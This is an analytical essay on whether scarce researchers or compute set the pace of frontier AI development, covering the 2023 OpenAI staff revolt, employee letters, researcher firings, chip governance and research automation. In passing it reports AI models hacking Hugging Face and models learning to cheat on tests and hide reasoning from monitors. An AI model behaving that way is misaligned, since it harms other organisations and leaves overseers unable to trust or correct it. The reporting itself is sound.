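OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it and had hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". By Monday, 505 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Employees Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). The reported total soon reached 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent.

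OpenAI employees demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors and reinstate Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and that all the existing directors then resign. Otherwise the employees might follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, as Personnel Today's *OpenAI staff could quit unless board resigns* (2023) reports. Altman was back as chief executive within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

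This threat met every condition. If the board had refused, it would have had almost no company left, and it could not have replaced 747 people quickly enough to matter. Microsoft's promise meant the employees could leave on Friday and start work on Monday with the same colleagues.

Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its plans, according to The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft if board doesn't quit*. Olson's argument implies a lot of free riding in a group of 770. But employees who could lose the share sale had a strong reason to want the threat to succeed, and signing carried little risk once 500 colleagues had signed. We can't tell how many signed for the money,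 out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

The board had cited its duty of oversight, and the staff overrode it. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, felt that Altman was releasing products too quickly. Sutskever had backed the dismissal but then signed the letter against it. The staff may still have been right about the board, which never explained its decision in detail, and a later investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But the case shows that researchers can use a joint threat to remove a check on a company as well as to impose one.

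Some of the staff who worried most about safety seem not to have signed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by mid-May 2024. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of its web page lists 1,171 signatories, and later reports put the number above 1,200.

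They include Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and senior people at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said on a podcast the same week that developers might have to pace progress so that society could prepare.

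The signatories did not threaten to leave or to stop work. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they also wanted the government to prepare ways of slowing down, not to slow anything yet. That helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Many of the 1,200 signatories never agreed to a joint refusal to work, so anyone organizing one could not assume their support.

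The letter may still make a later threat easier. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that it creates common knowledge, meaning that people know what others think and know that others know it too. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown now has a list of colleagues who might join her, including some whose departure would hurt her company most. But senior executives signed it too, so it is hard to describe the letter as staff pressure on their bosses.

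### Pressure on OpenAI's politics

The strongest claims about researchers' power come from *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), which Axios published on 2 October. Curi reports that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other companies. Top researchers have "enormous leverage" because they are so scarce and so highly paid. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

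Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation. The spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast the technology's capabilities are advancing. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

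Most of these people have reasons to tell the story as they do. Researchers who want more influence benefit if others believe they already have it. OpenAI does not want to appear to give in to its staff, and someone who dislikes its new positions may prefer to blame employees. The investor's remark is somewhat better evidence, since investors have no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of staff, but it is still one anonymous opinion.

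### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang on 1 October, the day before Curi's article appeared. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

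The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones to show their Signal chats with him. Some of these chats had been set to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

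The three deny sharing any secrets, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal that developers should avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. He wrote that he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

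OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, but OpenAI has not published the others.

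OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak, since a design that competitors would want to copy is a legitimate secret. It could also have found a real breach of the rules and punished it more harshly because the people involved were troublesome. Either way, Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations the three made after their dismissal, including outside assessment and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. It later announced that it had run a pilot inside the company with staff from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

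The case also suggests that scarcity protects some researchers much more than others. Balesni and Korbak had led a well-known paper on monitoring models' reasoning, with co-authors from four frontier developers, but OpenAI could dismiss them without delaying its next model. People who train the largest models have more leverage, and safety researchers can use that leverage only if those colleagues are willing to act with them.

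### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. They worried that models were learning to cheat on tests and to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. More than two dozen people described the debate, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

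Two dozen sources cannot show how common this view is among thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. According to Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

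Staff can also win allies outside the company by talking to the press. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. If Congress acts on their warnings, the staff will have influenced their employers without threatening to leave.

### What else moved the executives

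Executives had other reasons to become more cautious in 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public, and politicians were preparing new rules. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. The companies might therefore have backed the same bills even if their researchers had been easy to replace.

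The 2023 revolt is the clearest evidence that staff can change an outcome. Investors, company leaders and Microsoft spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated, but on Sunday night the board appointed someone else. On Monday the staff published their letter, and Altman returned within days. The letter was not the only cause, since the other pressures continued and some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero, but those pressures had failed before the staff joined in.

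Brockman's donation is the next strongest evidence, because the researchers had objected to something specific and he then dropped it. But the political group had other critics, and a donation that looked useful in the spring may have looked like a liability after the summer's incidents. The state bills are weaker evidence, because so many people outside OpenAI wanted the same thing.

A fair test would be a case in which researchers pushed against every other important pressure. Google's Pentagon contract in 2026 comes closest, and the staff lost. But reports of their letter mention no joint threat to leave, so the case is a better test of petitions than of scarce researchers' power to withdraw their work. On this evidence, staff can probably tip a decision when investors or the public already lean their way, or when the company would lose little by conceding. Nobody has yet shown that a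 few hundred researchers can force a frontier developer to accept a large commercial loss.

### Limits on the threat

A researcher who leaves before her shares vest can lose millions of dollars. A competitor can make up the loss, but nobody will pay her to leave the industry. Outside offers therefore strengthen a threat to change employers much more than a threat to stop frontier work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow progress, because researchers who move to a competitor continue the same research there.

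Confidentiality terms make it harder to explain a threat to outsiders or to organise one across companies. Kokotajlo gave up equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 to be free to criticise it. Staff planning a joint threat also need to talk privately, and at OpenAI, unapproved private messages counted against the three researchers. A company that learns of a plan early can dismiss the organisers before the group is large enough to matter.

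A threat can also succeed but do little for safety if competitors' staff don't join in. Suppose researchers at the leading company win a three-month pause, and its nearest competitor is two months behind. If the competitor keeps going, it is a month ahead when the pause ends. The researchers could ask their company to pause on the condition that others do too, but they have no leverage over the people at those other companies. Their leverage over their own company may also disappear once AI systems can do their work.

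US competition law bars rival companies from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to slow down could count as a restriction. Employees have more freedom, because the law exempts much ordinary labour organising and protects staff who act together over pay and working conditions. But refusing to build a dangerous model may not count as a dispute over working conditions, and the protection generally excludes supervisors, including many leading researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* avoided most of this difficulty by asking the government to act, since even competitors are allowed to lobby together.

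### Whether specialists should have this power

Nobody elected these researchers. Many own shares in the companies they hope to influence, and understanding large training runs may give them no special insight into war or politics. When Google's employees opposed the Pentagon contract, they were trying to stop an elected government from making a lawful purchase.

Defenders of the researchers can reply that nobody elected Altman or Amodei either, and that anyone may refuse to do work she thinks is wrong. In most jobs, that freedom gives people little power, because the employer can hire someone else. If the researchers are as scarce as claimed, the employer can't replace them, and a joint refusal comes close to a veto. The objection that nobody elected the researchers is therefore most serious when their threat is most effective.

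Researchers can partly answer it by using their leverage to make their companies accountable to someone else, such as outside evaluators or a public regulator. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this approach because its signatories asked a government to develop the means of control. In the 2023 revolt, by contrast, staff used their power to replace the only body that could dismiss their chief executive.

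## The contrasting case in which compute sets the pace

A threat to resign has little force if the company can hire a replacement to use the same chips. It normally could in a compute-dominated world, where progress depends mainly on the amount of compute, and a competent team of ordinary specialists can do the work, such as keeping a training run stable on thousands of chips. There would be many thousands of these specialists, and good engineers from other fields could learn the job in a year or two.

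Both conditions are necessary. If progress followed compute but only a few hundred people could use it well, companies would still compete for those people, and most consequences of the scarcity claim would still follow.

### What companies and states would do

If compute sets the pace, companies bid for chips and electricity. For a year or so this is much like bidding for researchers, because factories can make only so many chips and one company's purchase leaves fewer for its rivals. But high prices lead chipmakers to build more factories, so the bidding eventually adds capacity. That speeds up the race more than bidding for a fixed pool of researchers, which mostly moves the same people around. Researchers can also resign, whereas a company that is outbid for new chips keeps its old ones.

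Hiring from rivals matters less, because know-how adds little capability without the hardware to use it. In the espionage example, a state that stole all the leader's methods but had only a tenth as many chips was still about ten months behind.

States would restrict chip exports before they thought about visas. American rules already forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though not giving them remote access to computing power, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). When chips are short, a chip that goes to a home company instead of a foreign rival changes the gap between them by two, just as a researcher's move does. If nobody at home wants the chip and the factory makes one fewer, the gap changes by only one.

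Epoch AI expects export controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, and is less sure about later years. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If compute sets the pace, China's travel restrictions on AI staff achieve little because other specialists could do the same work, though Beijing seems to believe otherwise.

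Whoever can switch off a developer's chips would have power over safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Any of them could in principle slow Anthropic down by withholding compute. But they earn more when their customers use more compute, so they have little commercial reason to do this for safety. A government that licensed data centres would be a more likely source of caution than a joint threat by researchers.

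| | A few hundred researchers set the pace | Compute sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bid for | Researchers, whose number grows slowly | Chips and power, whose supply grows with investment |
| A rival that learns a secret method | May catch up | Still needs the chips to use it |
| States turn first to | Visas and exit controls | Chip export controls |
| Caution depends on | Researchers who can threaten to leave | Owners and regulators of data centres |

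### A formula for researchers and compute

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

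With equal weights and one unit of each input, F starts at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). Doubling the researchers gives 2/(1 + 0.5), or 1.33, and halving them gives 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes ((√K + √L)/2)², so doubling the researchers gives 1.46 and halving them gives 0.73.

| Number of researchers | Change in output at elasticity 0.5 | Change in output at elasticity 2 |
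|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | +82% | +333% |
| Twice as many | +33% | +46% |
| Half as many | −33% | −27% |
| A tenth as many | −82% | −57% |

When the elasticity is low, compute becomes a bottleneck as soon as the company adds researchers. The extra researchers help less because they have to wait for chips. But losing researchers hurts more, because chips can't do their work. A company can therefore have good reason not to hire more researchers and still badly need to keep the ones it has.

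The elasticity hardly matters for small changes in staff. If one researcher in 200 leaves, output falls by about a quarter of a percent in both columns. The elasticity becomes important when a large part of the staff leaves at once, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023.

These figures also assume that the company starts with researchers and compute in balance. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the company has four times as many researchers as would balance its compute. Doubling the researchers then adds only 11 percent, and halving them subtracts 17 percent. If it has four times as much compute as would balance its researchers, doubling the researchers adds 67 percent and halving them subtracts 44 percent. So with a low elasticity, either researchers or compute could set the pace, depending on which is in short supply. A high elasticity is compatible only with compute setting the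 pace, because more chips could then make up for lost researchers.

### Why high pay fits both worlds

In Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, the best researcher is so valuable because compute is scarce. Huge pay packages therefore don't prove that people set the pace.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A researcher whose judgement made that compute 1 percent more productive would be worth about $59 million to the company over those six months, but its research would slow by only about 1 percent if she left. Researchers could therefore earn very high pay even if compute almost entirely determined the pace of research.

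A researcher's advantage over the next-best person can be small, but the cost of the compute she directs magnifies it, just as the number of users does in the superstar effect.

We would learn more from companies that have plenty of chips and still trail their rivals. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has expanded its data centres quickly but rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Renting chips to competitors would be odd if chips were all a company needed to lead. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Meta had a lot of compute in 2025, but its models were behind when it began its recruiting drive.

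These cases count against the strictest version of the compute view, though SpaceX may earn more by renting out its compute than by using it. The missing factor could also have been better data, better management or customers, rather than a few hundred exceptional researchers.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it should increase its compute per employee in response. In 27 yearly observations, the companies' response implied an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and people good substitutes.

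Whitfill and Wu's second version accounts for the growth of frontier models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need bigger experiments as the models grow. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending fell, as it would if extra researchers couldn't replace the experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company also ran more near-frontier experiments.

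So the same data support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first version's headline estimate doesn't look very stable. It drops to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold between the two conclusions, when they calculate the price of compute differently. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

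But the second relies on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

Both estimates have a more basic problem when applied to the scarcity claim. The staff figures don't separate researchers from people in operations, and the model treats all labour as equally good. Even with a perfect estimate, we would therefore know what happens when a company loses half its staff, but not what happens when it loses its best ten researchers.

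Later papers leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, experimental compute and training compute as separate potential bottlenecks.

### How much of the progress comes from scale

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to separate the effect of training compute on scores in a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from three other influences: progress shared by all developers, each developer's lasting advantage, and factors specific to individual models.

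At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30 to 85 percent and training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Shared progress over roughly the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Scale alone could explain the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

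This is the best evidence for the compute view, but it has gaps. Some of the compute figures for the largest models are outside estimates, although leaving those models out doesn't change the main result. The analysis also excludes reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since.

Even if the result is right, compute can explain most progress over the years without deciding who leads in a given month. Suppose two developers have equal compute, but one's methods are twice as efficient. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the espionage example, that developer is about three months ahead. The forum commenter thought Meta and xAI trailed the front-runners by a similar amount, two to five months. Efficiency can also differ by much more than a factor of two. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its compute about 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek, though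 such gains may be easier for developers with small models.

However, those advantages don't clearly belong to a company's researchers as a group. Within a single company, the more efficient models could get over 40 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones. If a company's best people knew how to make models efficient reliably, its models should vary less in efficiency, unless it deliberately made them for different purposes.

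### Ideas that need scale to pay off

Researchers' ideas may depend on compute. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7.

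Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer produced a 352-fold gain. A later change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data produced a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

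If compute sets the pace, a company with little of it gains less from the same idea, so a leaked method helps most the rivals that already have many chips. A company with little compute may also overlook a good idea because the idea looks ordinary in a small test. Restricting a country's compute could therefore slow its discoveries as well as its training runs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have the most compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But they could also afford the best researchers, so their record is consistent with either compute or researchers setting the pace.

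Progress was concentrated in two advances, which gives some support to the view that researchers set the pace. The few people capable of making the next such advance could matter enormously, but their employer might still gain no lasting lead. Google's researchers published the transformer design, and soon any competent team could use it.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. The extrapolation is therefore long, and small errors in the growth rates would greatly change the factor of 352. Their total comes to 3,360, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better training data might account for some of it, and experience helps in choosing data.

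### What developers spend on experiments, chips and people

Most of developers' research compute does not go into training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation, unreleased models and other research. The same calculation gives 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Zhipu.

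The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that journalists saw, which included a forecast for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. Even so, the final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up half the total. Developers evidently spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. This is where good judgement can save the most compute, and also where a shortage of chips slows good researchers down.

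Spending on compute has since grown very fast. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI's chip-user data. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects this year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so money is not the only limit.

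If 300 key researchers each earned $30 million a year, about what Epoch AI estimates a star earns, their pay would total $9 billion, or just over 1 percent of that capital spending. This comparison understates the relative cost of researchers, because data centres last for years, much of their capacity serves customers, and the four companies also invest in things unrelated to frontier research.

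Anthropic's accounts allow a fairer comparison of compute and staff pay. In 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It recorded $1.2 billion in stock-based pay that year. In the first half of 2026, compute for research and internal use cost at least 2.7 times as much as stock-based pay for the whole staff.

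But the recorded pay leaves out salaries and most of the shares that Anthropic has promised its employees. NDTV Profit reports that the company expects to record $23.7 billion for these shares over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion a year, close to what its research compute would cost at the early 2026 rate. The shares go to sales staff as well as researchers, and compute spending is still rising. Even so, a frontier developer may soon spend about as much on its employees as on research compute.

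A large compute budget doesn't prove that compute sets the pace, either. The scarcer input takes the larger share of spending when the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, and the more plentiful input does when it is above 1. Heavy spending on chips could therefore mean that chips are the bottleneck or that they are replacing labour. Both explanations suggest that a shortage of ordinary research labour isn't holding developers back, though a shortage of exceptional researchers still might be.

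### Why chips are easier to govern than people

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Regulators can detect large data centres, count the chips in them and keep chips away from particular buyers. A government can count researchers too, but it can't measure what they know or take back an idea they have learned.

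Outsiders can already roughly count the chips used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s. An inspector inside the building could count them much more precisely, but no inspection would reveal how many failed experiments a researcher remembers.

The supply chain is also concentrated. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia has a huge share of the market for AI chips. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A few governments can therefore influence nearly every frontier data centre through a few companies. To control know-how in the same way, they would have to keep track of hundreds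 of people who can change jobs at any time.

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Denain and Wu point out that people discussing such thresholds often mean the final training run, which accounts for a minority of research compute. A limit on final runs alone would leave most experiments unrestricted. A common rule on all research compute, like the one in Gan's model, would cover them, but it would be harder to check because a regulator could count every chip without knowing what the chips were used for. Anthropic, for example, treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides it between research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

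### Ways around the controls

Smugglers can get some chips past export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade records can have other causes. That sum is tiny compared with American capital spending, but it is more than eight times what MiniMax and Zhipu together spent on research compute in a year. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

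Distributed training could make a large run harder to find. A developer could split the work among many small data centres, each of which trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. They used small models, and a frontier run is harder to coordinate this way. Splitting a run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a regulator that tracked sales from the factory could still notice that tens of thousands were missing.

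Gains in efficiency are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. The larger figure probably overstates what a team could do alone, because it counts only the compute used to train the small model and leaves out any larger model whose answers it learned from. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less.

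Controls on large data centres can therefore delay a dangerous capability, but they can't keep it scarce for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, well below the European threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to watch more and more developers.

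Export controls also give researchers in the restricted country a reason to look for such savings. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and credits DeepSeek's researchers with several clever methods. So a government that withholds chips makes its rival's best researchers more valuable and gives the rival more reason to stop them from leaving.

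## What changes when AI systems do the research

Research automation means AI systems carry out AI research tasks in place of people. A model running on a company's chips writes code, launches experiments and reads the results. Training a researcher takes years, but a company can start another thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the chips for them. For any task that AI does well, research labour therefore grows with the compute budget, and the shortage of people matters only for the remaining tasks.

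OpenAI's researchers already use a lot of compute this way by handing work to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, compared with about $350,000 a year for a junior research scientist there. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices, so they probably overstate what the agents cost it. Agents put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

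Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that monitoring the agents can add about 20 percent to the compute used to run them. A company that automates research may therefore need fewer people but be even shorter of compute.

### Which tasks go first

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete different tasks without help:

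| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Agents are most often used to write code, but they do some kinds of coding badly. They are much better at watching a training run, which is part of leading a large one. The rates also depend on which tasks people hand over, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

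People still make most decisions about what to work on. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and stopped with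 more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. When they found problems while reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

This tested the judgement that is supposed to make key researchers scarce, and the agents failed. But the test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since trained stronger models.

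AI may already be better than human researchers at smaller choices. Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what the human had chosen. The best model's suggestion was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. A next step is a much smaller decision than whether to spend three months on a project. But on another Anthropic test, of taste in safety research, Zvi reports that newer models do worse than older ones once a shortcut is removed, and some do worse than chance. He adds that the models may just disagree with the people who designed the test about what good research is.

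### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the best-known measure of how much AI research and development is automated. It runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where no human is involved. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of the company's work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, but did not reach level 5 in any area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

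Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI to assess AI's work carries its own risk. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress. If Claude led every routine task but people made the five decisions that determined whether the next model was any good, the index could be very high and those people would still set the pace.

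In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that this means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents still rarely did high-level planning. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

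OpenAI estimates that by October, agents were completing 35 percent of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13 percent in March, and 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 percent. Like Anthropic's index, these estimates come from a company that gains when investors believe its models are improving.

### What METR found at Anthropic

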